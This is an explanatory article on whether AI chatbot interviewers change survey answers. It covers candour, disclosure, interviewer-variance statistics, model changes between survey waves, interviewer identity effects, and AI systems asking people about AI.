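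Even so, the evidence doesn't show that the interviewer caused the whole nine-point gap. Of the 86 questions where NatCen had expected no effect of mode, 49% still differed after the controls. Some of these were yes-or-no questions about the respondent's employer, which may well have had a flattering answer that the researchers overlooked. Others may reflect differences between the samples that the controls missed. Panel members had typically completed three earlier surveys, and people who keep answering surveys may differ from those who open the door to a stranger, or may answer differently with practice. The response rate for the home visits was also considerably lower than in earlier rounds, so the fall from 17% to 14% could partly reflect a change in who agreed to talk. The measured differences between the samples seem to explain little of the gap, and the interviewer probably explains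 a lot of it, but only random assignment could show how much.

In the home interview, most respondents took the interviewer's laptop and answered the detailed questions on job tasks and those on well-being in private. The gaps between the surveys were smaller for these questions, averaging 2.4 percentage points for job tasks and 2.9 for well-being, compared with 3.5 overall. Butt and colleagues suggest that an interviewer sitting across the room may still affect what people enter. The remaining gaps might also be due to the 17% of respondents who did not complete both parts by themselves.

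Neither arm of the survey used an AI interviewer. A chatbot asking about job satisfaction might have found 23% dissatisfied, like the web form, or 14%, like the in-person interviewer with a laptop. Experiments with LLMs could show which is more likely, but they mostly measure other things.

### Comfort, quantity and accuracy

Studies of candour with AI interviewers collect three kinds of evidence, and writers often confuse them. Most often, researchers ask people afterwards how comfortable they felt. Some studies measure how much people disclose by counting words, topics or admissions. Very few check the answers against records, which is the only direct way to find out whether the answers were true.

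The results on comfort mildly favour AI interviewers. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, had 64 people discuss stress caused by technology with a chatbot running on GPT-4o (May 2024 version). Fourteen found it easier to disclose things to the chatbot than they would to a human, six would have preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), the 66 respondents generally found a short AI interview clear and comfortable but had mixed feelings about the absence of a human interviewer, and 15 said they missed human interaction. The researchers nevertheless advise against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics.

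Nesta, the British innovation agency, got more varied reactions in its own trials. Guillaud quotes its chief technology officer, Mallory Durran, who reports that some participants found the tool less judgmental and found it easier to talk without having to look another person in the eye. People sceptical of AI kept their answers short. People interviewed in a second language gave much richer answers when they could switch to the language they were most at ease in, but that improvement has little to do with embarrassment.

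Average comfort ratings can be high while drinkers, debtors and non-voters are still editing their answers. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau found that whether graduates considered a question sensitive depended partly on their own record, so a question about failing grades bothered those who had received one. In most samples, the people with something to hide on a given question are a minority, so the average mainly reflects people for whom honesty was easy.

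People also keep discomfort to themselves. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests whether simulated participants can stand in for human ones when researchers evaluate AI interviewers. For each AI interviewer, the researchers read the eight human and eight simulated transcripts with the lowest comfort ratings. In both sets, reserved participants were especially uneasy about discussing subjects such as discrimination in detail, but the human participants were less likely to say so during the interview. They often answered the question and complained about it in the survey afterward, so a researcher who judged their comfort from the transcript would miss it. This reticence looks very much like the tact that people show a human interviewer.

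### How much people tell it

How much people disclose is easier to measure than how comfortable they feel, but harder to interpret. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) describes a pilot in which a research organisation offered participants in its cash-transfer study a chat with an AI about stress. About 79% accepted. Many who started with a single word went on to describe how money trouble, caring for relatives, health and work affected one another. But OpenResearch reports no comparison group that answered a human or an ordinary form, so the pilot can't show whether people disclosed more to the AI. The people most reluctant to discuss their stress with a chatbot were also presumably among the 21% who declined.

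Follow-up questions also lengthen answers, whether or not people feel judged. Someone asked about stress five times will say more than someone given one empty text box. To show that the machine makes people franker, an experiment has to keep the number and wording of the questions the same and vary only who appears to ask them, as Lucas and colleagues did.

Studies that come closer to this design do not all favour the machine. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which each person answered questions about personal matters such as money, relationships and health from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. Hidden operators ran both machines from a script so that they asked the same questions as the human. *Tell Me More!* (2021), an earlier analysis of these experiments by Guy Laban and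 colleagues, reported that people overall disclosed more to the human than to the machines. No LLM was involved, and a scripted robot gives people less reason to elaborate than a chatbot that responds to their last remark. But participants disclosed less to the smart speaker than to the human even though it gave them plenty of privacy.

This result and that of Lucas and colleagues can both be right. People may need less courage to confide in a machine, but they may also have less reason to, because a long answer is more worthwhile when the listener nods, remembers and cares. People who fear judgement may therefore say more to software, while those who want to be understood may say more to a human. The average for a sample would then depend on how many of each it contains.

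Causal Map, the company behind the AI interviewer Qualia, argues in its guidance that people put less effort into managing the impression they make when looking bad has milder consequences for them. It lists over-disclosure, misplaced trust and biased measurement as the risks.

### From more disclosure to more truth

Researchers who have no records to check answers against usually assume that more reports of an embarrassing behaviour mean better data. That is reasonable when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as with illegal drugs, which few adults falsely claim to have taken. It fails when some people exaggerate, because adolescents who overstate their drinking, or participants who tell a chatbot outrageous things for fun, would also push the numbers up. In Tourangeau and Smith's study, the sign of better data was that men's and women's counts of sexual partners moved closer together,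 which can happen without every count rising.

Persistent probing also makes frankness harder to measure. A woman who has named two sources of stress and is then asked "Is there anything else that weighs on you?" may remember a third that matters to her, or may name one only because another answer seems to be expected. Either answer adds to the amount disclosed, and the transcript does not show why she gave it.

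A chatty machine may bring the social pressure back. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested this in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave the rating on the same computer were more generous than those who used a different computer or paper. The participants knew that computers have no feelings, and the machines were far less capable than modern chatbots.

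Survey chatbots show a similar pattern. According to Tirumala and colleagues, a study by Rhim and colleagues in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, found that a more conversational chatbot got people to reveal more about themselves but also drew slightly more socially desirable answers. These effects can occur together, though the usual argument treats them as opposites. A respondent can talk at length about his drinking, with examples and feelings, and still make it sound as though he is cutting down. The chatbot's warmth may encourage him to say more and also make him want to impress it.

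If this carries over to LLMs, design choices that make an interview more pleasant also make people less frank on sensitive questions. A plain text box that asks "How many drinks did you have last week?" gives no sign that anyone is listening. An LLM that opens with a friendly greeting and replies "Thank you for being so honest about that" signals that it is evaluating the answer and that it approves of honesty, or at least of sounding honest. A synthetic voice with breaths and pauses would strengthen the impression that someone is listening. Lind and colleagues' results with faces suggest that such cues can affect people's answers even when they don't believe they are talking to a human.

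Fear of consequences is the other obstacle, and people can feel it even when they know they are talking to a machine. Some of Jacobsen and colleagues' participants worried, with reason, about what would happen to their data. A human interviewer forgets most of what she hears, but a chatbot's transcript often passes through a commercial provider's servers, and few respondents can judge who will read it or what a future model will learn from it. Embarrassing questions and incriminating ones may therefore call for different interviewers. Someone may tell a chatbot about incontinence more readily than a young interviewer of the opposite sex, yet prefer to tell a trusted person about undeclared income or an expired visa. Employees also have a motive to praise their manager when their company has commissioned the AI interviewer. People who do trust a chatbot may give it identifying details they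 would not want on file. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested privacy controls for interview chatbots with 188 participants.

Uneven trust in AI can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose people who like AI confide more in it than they would in a human, and people who distrust it confide less. If trust varies with age or education, the survey will show differences between those groups that come from their opinions of chatbots. An ordinary web form avoids this problem because it has no chatbot for respondents to trust or distrust.

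### What a decisive test would need

None of the LLM studies above compares sensitive answers with a record, and none randomly assigns people to answer the same sensitive questions through an AI interviewer, a human or a plain web form. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau's design could do both with little change. Researchers would draw a sample of graduates, recruit them all in the same way, and only then assign them at random to a web form, a text chatbot, an AI voice or a human on the telephone. People who dislike machines could not avoid the machine groups at the outset, but they could still leave once they learned their group, so the researchers would also have to compare the records of those who stayed and those who left.

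The sample would have to be fairly large, because only people with something to hide provide evidence on this question. If 30% of graduates with a failing grade conceal it from a human interviewer and 20% conceal it from an AI, a study needs about 290 such graduates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If half of all graduates have a failing grade, that means about 580 interviews per group, which is easy for software and affordable with human interviewers. Detecting a smaller difference, such as one would expect between a chatbot and a web form, would take many more interviews. With rates of 20% and 15%, each group would need about 900 graduates with a failing grade.

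Grades are a convenient case because researchers can check them against records. Official registers also show whether people voted, and blood or urine tests can reveal smoking and recent drug use. But there is no such record of how satisfied people are with their jobs or what they think of immigrants, and these are the subjects on which researchers most want to use AI interviewers. For such opinions they would have to rely on indirect methods such as the list experiment. Half the respondents see, for example, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing their view of it. If direct answers to an AI interviewer came closer to that estimate than direct answers to a web form did,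 that would be fair evidence that people were more candid with the AI. However, the estimates are noisy and assume that people report their counts honestly.

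## What happens to error when one model conducts every interview

If a chatbot makes people slightly less frank than a web form would, it probably does so in every interview. Human interviewers also bias answers, but a survey organisation usually employs dozens of them, and their errors partly cancel out because the biases differ in direction. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much error remains. It also applies when one interviewer conducts every interview, though few survey organisations would allow that.

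### Twenty interviewers or one

The formula gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering, here by interviewer, inflates the variance of an estimate. If each interviewer conducts b interviews and r is the intra-interviewer correlation, then

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × r

*Separating Interviewer and Sampling Point Effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) takes the design effect formula from a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. When r is 0, it makes no difference who asks the questions, and the design effect is 1. When r is 1, everyone who talks to the same interviewer gives the same answer, so 1,000 interviews by 20 interviewers contain no more information than 20 interviews.

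Most measured values of r are small. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, report a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, put the usual range at 0 to 0.05, citing Groves and Magilavy's *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986) and a 1962 study by Kish, among others. Most of the telephone surveys that Groves and Magilavy studied had only 30 to 40 interviewers, too few for a stable estimate of r. They pooled nine surveys to get a more stable estimate, which was somewhat lower than earlier studies had reported.

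In the European Social Survey, which sends interviewers to people's homes in a few dozen countries, r depends heavily on the country. Beullens and Loosveldt averaged it over 48 questions in each of six rounds between 2002 and 2012. It stayed around 0.02 in Finland and Norway and between 0.03 and 0.06 in the UK, but never fell below 0.21 in Bulgaria or Ukraine. Some of this could reflect regional differences in opinion, since interviewers tend to work near home, but adjusting for region and population density removed little of the effect in the countries where it was largest.

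If 20 people each conduct 50 of a survey's 1,000 interviews and r is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Measuring error in standard deviations makes different questions comparable. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average, and the standard error is the typical distance between a survey's average and the average for the whole population. Here the standard error is √(1.98/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations, which is about 40% more than if the interviewers had no effect. The typical values in *The anchoring method* (2022), 35 interviews per interviewer and an r of 0.03, also roughly double the variance.

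Now suppose that one of the 20 interviewers conducts all 1,000 interviews. An r of 0.02 means that 2% of the variance in answers comes from the interviewers' offsets, the amounts by which each of them shifts the average answer. A typical offset is therefore √0.02, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With 20 interviewers, the offsets partly cancel and their average is typically about 0.03, but with one interviewer the full offset remains in the result. The formula gives a design effect of 20.98 and a typical error of about 0.145 standard deviations.

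The researcher who analyses these interviews will not see that figure. The interviewer has shifted everyone's answers by the same amount, so their spread looks normal, and the usual calculation gives a standard error of about 0.031. Collecting more interviews shrinks the reported error and leaves the real one almost unchanged:

| Who conducts the interviews | Error the researcher reports | Typical actual error |
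|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 50 interviews each | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1 person, 1,000 interviews | 0.031 | 0.145 |
| 1 person, 10,000 interviews | 0.010 | 0.142 |

On a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The single interviewer's survey would then have a reported standard error of 1.6 points but a typical error of about 7, and its 95% confidence interval would contain the right figure only about a third of the time. A researcher with 20 interviewers can compare their averages and calculate r. With only one interviewer, the variance between interviewers becomes a bias that she can't distinguish from what the population thinks.

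One interviewer does as well as the 20 only if their offset is below about 0.03, and someone picked at random from the same workforce would meet that standard less than one time in five. This is one reason Ackermann-Piek and colleagues recommend at most 10 to 50 interviews per interviewer, depending on experience and training. They also consider an r below 0.05 low enough to need no action, which makes sense under such a limit, but if one interviewer does everything, an r of 0.05 means a typical error of at least 0.22.

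### How neutral the model would have to be

The error of 0.145 is based on the assumption that the model's offset comes from the same spread as human interviewers' offsets, but a model may well be closer to neutral than a typical interviewer. Olson and colleagues trace interviewer effects to characteristics such as race, age and personality, the sound of interviewers' voices, and habits such as misreading questions. A text chatbot that presents the researcher's questions word for word has no voice and does not misread them.

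Training can also reduce interviewer effects, as Groves and Magilavy found when interviewing techniques changed. Some of the similarity among one interviewer's respondents may arise before the first question, because interviewers persuade different kinds of people to take part. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* points out that the usual estimates of r ignore this possibility. An AI interviewer that talks to members of an online panel doesn't recruit anyone, so it should not have that part of the offset, though the panel may have its own biases.

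However, a single model must be much more neutral than a typical human interviewer to match a team of them. Averaging the offsets of 20 interviewers shrinks them by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the model's offset must be less than a quarter the size of theirs, whatever the value of r. To match 50 interviewers, it must be about a seventh the size.

The calculation is also unfair to AI because it measures offsets from the average human interviewer rather than from the truth. If all 20 interviewers lead respondents to exaggerate how much they exercise, averaging their results does not remove the bias. Suppose this shared bias is 0.1 standard deviations. The 20 interviewers' typical error is then about 0.11, and an AI interviewer can be about 0.105 away from the truth and still match them. AI therefore has more room for error on embarrassing questions, where people tend to flatter themselves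 to a human listener. On a question nobody finds awkward, such as how often someone takes the bus, the margin is closer to 0.03.

A chatbot that writes its own follow-up questions can introduce a consistent bias in more ways than one that only reads out a questionnaire. Groves and Magilavy found that interviewers' behaviour affected the number and kind of answers people added after their first answer to an open question. If a model asks about costs more often than benefits, people will mention more costs. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, opinions became slightly more extreme after AI follow-up questions, which suggests that an AI interviewer can shift answers in one direction. They could detect the shift only because other participants had answered without the chatbot.

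If the interviewer shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, an estimate of how many Germans want less immigration will be wrong, but the difference between men and women will be unaffected. Using a single interviewer also avoids a problem caused by differences between human interviewers, which can make two answers seem more closely related than they are. In an invented survey by Beullens and Loosveldt, this happens to calorie intake and body mass index because one interviewer gets high figures for both and another gets low figures for both. When Beullens and Loosveldt allowed for interviewer effects in the real survey, the average relationship between pairs of answers weakened in every country, by 20% or more in Kosovo, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine. They found no sign that researchers had considered these effects in 221 journal articles from 2013 that used the survey's data.

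Using one AI interviewer would remove interviewer error from comparisons between groups only if it influenced every group equally. Groves and Magilavy found some evidence that interviewers affect elderly people more. If an AI interviewer does too, comparisons between age groups would still be wrong. Comparisons over time also require that the interviewer not change between surveys.

### Whether it is the same interviewer each time

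One model can ask different questions in identical situations, because the software picks each question partly at random, but it is still one interviewer with the same preferences throughout. Suppose it asks about costs 70% of the time and benefits 30% of the time. Chance determines which question each respondent gets, but about 700 of 1,000 respondents will be asked about costs. The ordinary standard error includes the noise that this randomness adds to individual answers, but it leaves out the lasting preference for costs, which is part of the offset.

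Changing the model can alter the interviewer much more. In pre-tests, Wuttke and colleagues found that the prompt they had tuned for GPT-4o worked markedly worse on GPT-5. A prompt written for GPT-5 might have worked as well or better, but they had no validated one. They report no figures from the pre-tests, and the failures they describe, such as too many follow-up questions, are in the interviewer's behaviour. It is unknown whether respondents would have expressed different views on migration if GPT-5 had interviewed them.

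In their main study, Wuttke and colleagues ran the text interviews on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the voice interviews on GPT Realtime from August 2025. Differences between spoken and typed answers could therefore come partly from the model, and they warn against reading their comparison as a pure effect of voice.

The software behind *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* is meant to work with any sufficiently capable model. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its developers also tried other models. This shows that the interviews can run on different models, but not that respondents would give each model the same answers.

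The same model can interview differently when given different instructions. *InterviewPlayground* compares five published AI interviewers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini and using the same topic guides, in interviews with 450 people about weight management, Asian American politics or AI at work. Two of the researchers work for Listen Labs, a company that runs AI interviews and recruited the participants. LLMRoleplay asked specific questions about every subtopic, moved on from covered topics with clear transitions, and collected the most relevant material. InterviewGPT tended to repeat a question when the answer was thin, and one participant complained of being asked the same question six times.

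InterviewGPT comes from an earlier paper by Wuttke and colleagues, published before GPT-5. Its repetitive questioning on GPT-5.4 mini resembles the excessive probing in their pre-tests, so prompts from the GPT-4 era may generally work poorly with later models. But all five interviewers ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so the comparison can't show whether InterviewGPT would have behaved better on an older model.

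In some studies, nobody knows which model conducted which interview. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* describes a study that gave participants a link to a customised version of ChatGPT and recommended a model, but neither controlled nor recorded the one each person used. Survey organisations routinely record who conducted each interview, and researchers need that information to calculate r. Some of the 66 respondents may have talked to a different model from the rest, and no later analysis could separate them.

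Researchers also change their own systems between waves. In the first wave of *AI Telephone Surveying*, the interviewer misheard uncommon words, and sometimes it and the respondent each waited for the other to speak. It also sometimes accepted an ambiguous answer and chose the category itself. If such a system always records "liberal" as "somewhat liberal", it makes the whole sample look more moderate. Before the second wave, the researchers programmed the interviewer to speak up after a silence, and respondents in that wave described it as more natural and better at understanding them. A difference between the two waves could therefore reflect the new version of the interviewer as well as a change in people's answers.

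Model providers may also make changes that researchers don't notice. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, warns that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and not always in a consistent direction. Users have only the providers' own descriptions to rely on. Wuttke and colleagues ran their text interviews on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, which should at least guard against an unannounced replacement in the middle of a study.

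A change of model matters most for surveys that track opinion over the years. Suppose a polling company asks 1,000 people the same question in two successive years, using a different model each time. If the two models' offsets are independent and as widely spread as those of human interviewers with an r of 0.02, they will typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, that would look like a 10-percentage-point change even if nobody had changed their mind. The spread may be smaller for models, but the company could not rule out such a shift from the two surveys alone.

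By contrast, an unannounced model update halfway through a single survey reduces error, because it works like bringing in a second interviewer. Under the same assumptions, the two versions' offsets partly cancel, and the typical error falls from 0.145 to about 0.105. The researcher, unaware of the update, would still report an error of about 0.03.

### How much do models differ in the answers they get?

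These calculations use the variation between human interviewers because the equivalent figure for models is missing. Most experiments that vary an AI interviewer don't measure it. In their NORC experiment, Barari and colleagues varied whether and how the chatbot probed, and measured the quality of the answers and how respondents felt about the interview. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, greatly changed the interviewer's behaviour and the questions it generated. *InterviewPlayground* measures, among other things, how much relevant material each interviewer collected and how many leading questions it asked. Two interviewers could collect equally rich material and still leave people with different opinions of a policy, or collect material of very different richness and find the same level of support.

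The study by Wuttke and colleagues could provide a more direct test. They used two versions of their prompt, one of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an "informed" one of about 3,000. Respondents also answered a standard questionnaire on migration after the interview, so it should be possible to check whether the longer prompt shifted their opinions. The paper does not report this comparison, and it lists interviewer effects among the open questions about AI interviewing.

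Studies of AI systems that judge answers provide related evidence, because AI interviewers also judge answers when they sort replies into categories. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families on scoring answers to job-interview questions. Across 4,600 ratings, the models disagreed with each other and scored the same answer inconsistently when they rated it again. They also used the five-point scale as if it had only about two categories. Asking questions is a different task, so these results are weak evidence about the size of an interviewer's offset. But they suggest that changing the model could change the recorded results even if respondents' words stayed the same.

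Researchers need to assign respondents to interviewers at random to separate an interviewer's influence from real differences between respondents. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues explain that this is rarely fully possible with human interviewers, because those who visit homes cover particular areas and those in call centres work particular shifts. Random assignment is easier with models, which can take any interview at any time. A researcher would need about 390 interviews with each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. But confirming that a model is as close to neutral as the average of 20 people would mean detecting a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, which takes more than 15,000 interviews per group.

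Estimating how much models differ in general would be harder still. Even if the offsets of five models were measured perfectly and followed a normal curve, the true spread could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated spread. Groves and Magilavy found that even 30 to 40 human interviewers were too few for a stable estimate from one survey. Models also learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so they may share a bias. Comparing models would not reveal it, just as comparing human interviewers does not reveal a bias they all have.

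## Does the interviewer's apparent identity change the answers?

When a company conducts 10,000 interviews in one synthetic woman's voice, every respondent hears the same apparent sex, race and accent, so any effect of these traits on the answers will not average out. The size of these effects therefore matters, as does whether they persist when respondents know they are not talking to a person.

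### Race and gender of human interviewers

Most of the research concerns race in the United States. *White Respondents and Race-of-Interviewer Effects* (Hatchett and Schuman, 1975) compared what white people in the Detroit area told Black and white interviewers face to face. On three of the four racial questions, respondents gave more tolerant answers to Black interviewers.

Black respondents also adapt their answers to the interviewer's race. *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes* analyses the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey. Black people interviewed by a white person were much more likely to express warmth and closeness towards whites than those interviewed by a Black person. Their warmth towards Black people did not depend on the interviewer's race. Schaeffer (1980), in *Evaluating Race-of-Interviewer Effects In a National Survey*,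 found effects on both Black and white respondents, and judged them large enough to justify matching interviewers and respondents by race for interviews about racial topics.

*Virtual Interviewers, Social Identities, and Survey Measurement Error* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2020) tabulates eleven such studies from 1968 to 2016, a few of them about Hispanic or Asian interviewers. Together, they tested 145 questions related to race or ethnicity and found an effect on 85 (59%). The four telephone studies found effects on 37 of 58 questions (64%), so hiding the interviewer's face did not remove them. The counts may be too high if researchers tended not to publish null results, and they don't measure the size of each effect.

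Over the telephone, respondents have to infer the interviewer's race from speech. Linguists led by John Baugh found that more than 80% of listeners could identify accents associated with particular races from the single word "Hello". But when Pew Research Center (2017) asked respondents at the end of a telephone survey of 3,769 adults to guess their interviewer's race or ethnicity, many guessed wrong, presumably because professional interviewers sound less distinctive than the speakers in an accent experiment. Respondents can only react to the race they think they hear, so a study that sorts interviews by the interviewer's actual race will tend to understate the effect of perceived race.

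Kane and Macaulay reported in 1993 that both men and women in a U.S. telephone survey gave more egalitarian answers, or criticised gender inequality more, when the interviewer was a woman, though men and women did so on different questions. Huddy and colleagues found a similar but small effect in 1997.

### Politeness, cues and recruitment

Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes describe two ways in which an interviewer's identity could change an answer in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*. The first is politeness. People treat an interview as a conversation with a stranger and avoid remarks that might insult the stranger's group, so a voter who dislikes a Black candidate may tell a Black interviewer that he is undecided. The second is that the interviewer acts as a cue. If, as Zaller argued, people answer from whatever is freshest in memory, talking to a competent, friendly Black interviewer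 may bring favourable images of Black people to mind. The voter then honestly reports an opinion that the interviewer helped to form.

Politeness explains well why Black respondents spoke more warmly of whites to a white interviewer but spoke no differently about Black people, since a white interviewer would hardly take offence at warmth towards Black people. The cue account better explains a 1971 result from Schuman and Converse, which Kim and colleagues cite. When asked for their favourite actors, Black respondents named more Black actors and fewer white ones when the interviewer was Black. Naming a white actor insults nobody, so it is more likely that the interviewer affected which actors came to mind, or led respondents to hear a general question as one about Black actors.

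A machine interviewer should help to separate the two accounts, because software cannot take offence. If politeness were the whole explanation, a recognisable accent would not bias the answers of people who know the voice is synthetic, whereas if the accent acts as a cue, it still would. The test is imperfect, though, because Nass, Moon and Carney found that people are polite to computers too.

Some apparent effects of the interviewer's race come from differences in who takes part, not in how people answer. Kim and colleagues combined 36 telephone surveys that Gallup and two media polling partnerships conducted before the 2008 presidential election, covering more than 223,000 registered voters in total. Black interviewers recorded more support for Barack Obama than white interviewers did, but this was because a larger share of their respondents were Black, and Black respondents were more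 likely to support him. Voting intention in a heavily covered election may also be harder to sway than an opinion on hiring preferences, so the finding does not refute the earlier studies of racial attitudes.

### Animated interviewers

Before LLMs, researchers gave machine interviewers an identity by drawing them a face. In *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2015) had 73 people in a laboratory answer government survey questions from an animated interviewer, whose replies were chosen by a hidden operator. People answered more accurately when the interviewer could clarify the questions. They smiled and nodded more when its face was livelier, but this did not affect accuracy. The questions were about housing, work and purchases, and an interviewer's face conveys little about those subjects.

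In 2020, Conrad and colleagues tested the effects of an interviewer's apparent race and gender. They filmed professional interviewers and transferred the movements to animated faces, producing 16 virtual interviewers, with two faces and two voices for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. The same movements appeared on faces of different races, so one interviewer's mannerisms could not explain a difference in answers. The 1,735 web respondents were evenly split between Black and white and between women and men. Black and white virtual interviewers each questioned nearly equal numbers of Black and white respondents, which rules out the recruiting effect that Kim and colleagues found.

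The virtual interviewer's gender had no effect on answers, although the questionnaire included six questions on men's and women's influence, careers and child care. The interviewer's race affected one reported result. People who opposed preferential hiring for Black people were more likely to say they opposed it strongly when the virtual interviewer was white. This is a weaker pattern than with human interviewers, whose race affected answers to 59% of questions. It could also be due to chance, because the questionnaire yielded at least eight measures of racial attitudes, and eight independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result even if race has no effect. The result is weak evidence that a drawn face can act as a cue, and the experiment needs repeating.

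Respondents also chose an interviewer for an imagined future survey. Among Black respondents, 79% picked a Black interviewer, while white respondents split almost evenly. About 60% of both women and men picked a woman. People who chose an interviewer of their own race had reported more polarised racial attitudes, which Conrad and colleagues take as a sign that the interviewer's visible race influenced some answers. But respondents chose after the interview, and people with stronger feelings about race may simply prefer an interviewer of their own race.

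Given these preferences, letting respondents choose an AI interviewer's voice could distort comparisons between racial groups. If most Black respondents chose a Black voice and white respondents did not, an effect of the voice would look like a difference of opinion between Black and white Americans.

### Voices and names for a language model

The main experiments with LLM interviewers vary how the software probes, or whether it speaks or types, but not who it appears to be, so they don't show whether a Scottish accent, a woman's name or a cartoon face changes what people tell an LLM. The closest evidence is about how people perceive an AI interviewer given as little identity as possible.

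In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave their voice interviewer no avatar so that participants would not react to a simulated person. The interviewer, which ran on a June 2025 preview of GPT-4o's real-time version, asked 15 students about their use of AI tools. Several students brought up job interviews, although neither the researchers' introduction nor their later questions mentioned hiring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people currently understand "AI interviewer" in terms of automated recruitment. The students' trust also depended on what they thought was at stake and on what using an AI interviewer implied about the organiser. So even without an avatar, some students saw the interviewer as a machine working for an institution. With 15 students and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether this altered their answers.

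An experiment on voice could follow Conrad and colleagues' design with a current model. Researchers would recruit people first and then randomly assign them to voices that differ in apparent race, gender or accent, with the same model asking the same fixed questions in every group. Each category would need several voices, so that the effect of one unusual voice isn't mistaken for an effect of race, gender or accent. A text version without a name would serve as the baseline. At the end, respondents would guess the interviewer's race and gender, as in Pew's survey. Detecting a five-point shift on an evenly divided question takes about 1,570 people per group. The model should write its own follow-ups only in a later experiment, because people who answer differently would then also get different questions, making the effect of the voice harder to isolate.

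The politics people attribute to an AI interviewer may affect their answers more than its accent does. A man who assumes a Californian company's chatbot leans left might soften his views on immigration, or exaggerate them to annoy it. Researchers could ask people beforehand where they think the chatbot stands, then randomly assign them to the chatbot or a web form with identical questions. If the chatbot gets milder answers than the form only among people who expect it to be left-wing, politeness would be a plausible reason.

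### An AI that asks about AI

A human interviewer's race affects answers most when the questions are about race. By the same logic, an AI interviewer's identity should matter most when the questions are about AI, especially if the company asking them also makes the AI. Anthropic is in that position when it uses Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on its own model, Claude.

Anthropic (2025) tested Claude as an interviewer on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. All came from crowdworker platforms but had another main job. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals and from instructions that included Anthropic's hypotheses about each group, and human researchers edited the plan. Claude then interviewed participants by text for 10 to 15 minutes. A researcher and Claude analysed the transcripts together, and a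 separate AI tool grouped the themes.

In an accompanying survey of the general sample, 86% said that AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, however, 55% of the same sample expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, and 69% mentioned the stigma that can come with using it at work. In 79% of the interviews with scientists, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI. People evidently felt able to criticise AI to an AI interviewer, though we can't tell from these figures how much criticism they held back.

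Anthropic warns that the crowdworkers may be more positive about AI or more experienced with it than other workers, and that knowing an AI was asking about AI could have changed their answers. It also found that 65% said AI mainly assisted them at work rather than doing tasks for them, while 47% of tasks in Claude conversations fit that description. Embarrassment about handing over work might explain the gap, but the two figures come from different people and count different things. After the interview, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with it at least five out of seven, though politeness could account for some of that.

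*What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with Anthropic's own users, whom the company invited in December 2025. On balance, 67% of people were rated as positive about AI. Claude conducted the interviews and programs built on Claude rated the sentiment, so any leniency towards AI that they share could affect both the interviews and the ratings. The interview also asked people what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand before it asked about their concerns. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have kept people positive.

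Three other influences on the 67% are harder to tell apart: who agreed to talk, who paid for the study, and the fact that the interviewer was an AI. The first is the easiest to gauge. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a web survey of 51,993 Americans from the polling company YouGov in November and December 2025, with no AI interviewer. In that survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses from AI, against 70% of those who did not use it at all. Restricting a sample to AI users can move a result by many points. Using AI may itself reduce worry, but a sample of users is skewed either way. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) adds that its participants held personal accounts and chose to respond, which could make them more likely to see benefits for themselves.

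Comparing the interviews by Anthropic's chatbot with the YouGov survey can't show how an AI interviewer affects answers, because the two measured concern differently. About 22% of interviewees brought up jobs and the economy as a concern themselves. In the survey, 64% of respondents worried about job losses, but they were shown a list of 20 possible harms, and the figure includes everyone who was at least somewhat worried. The gap is therefore not good evidence that people hid their fears from the chatbot.

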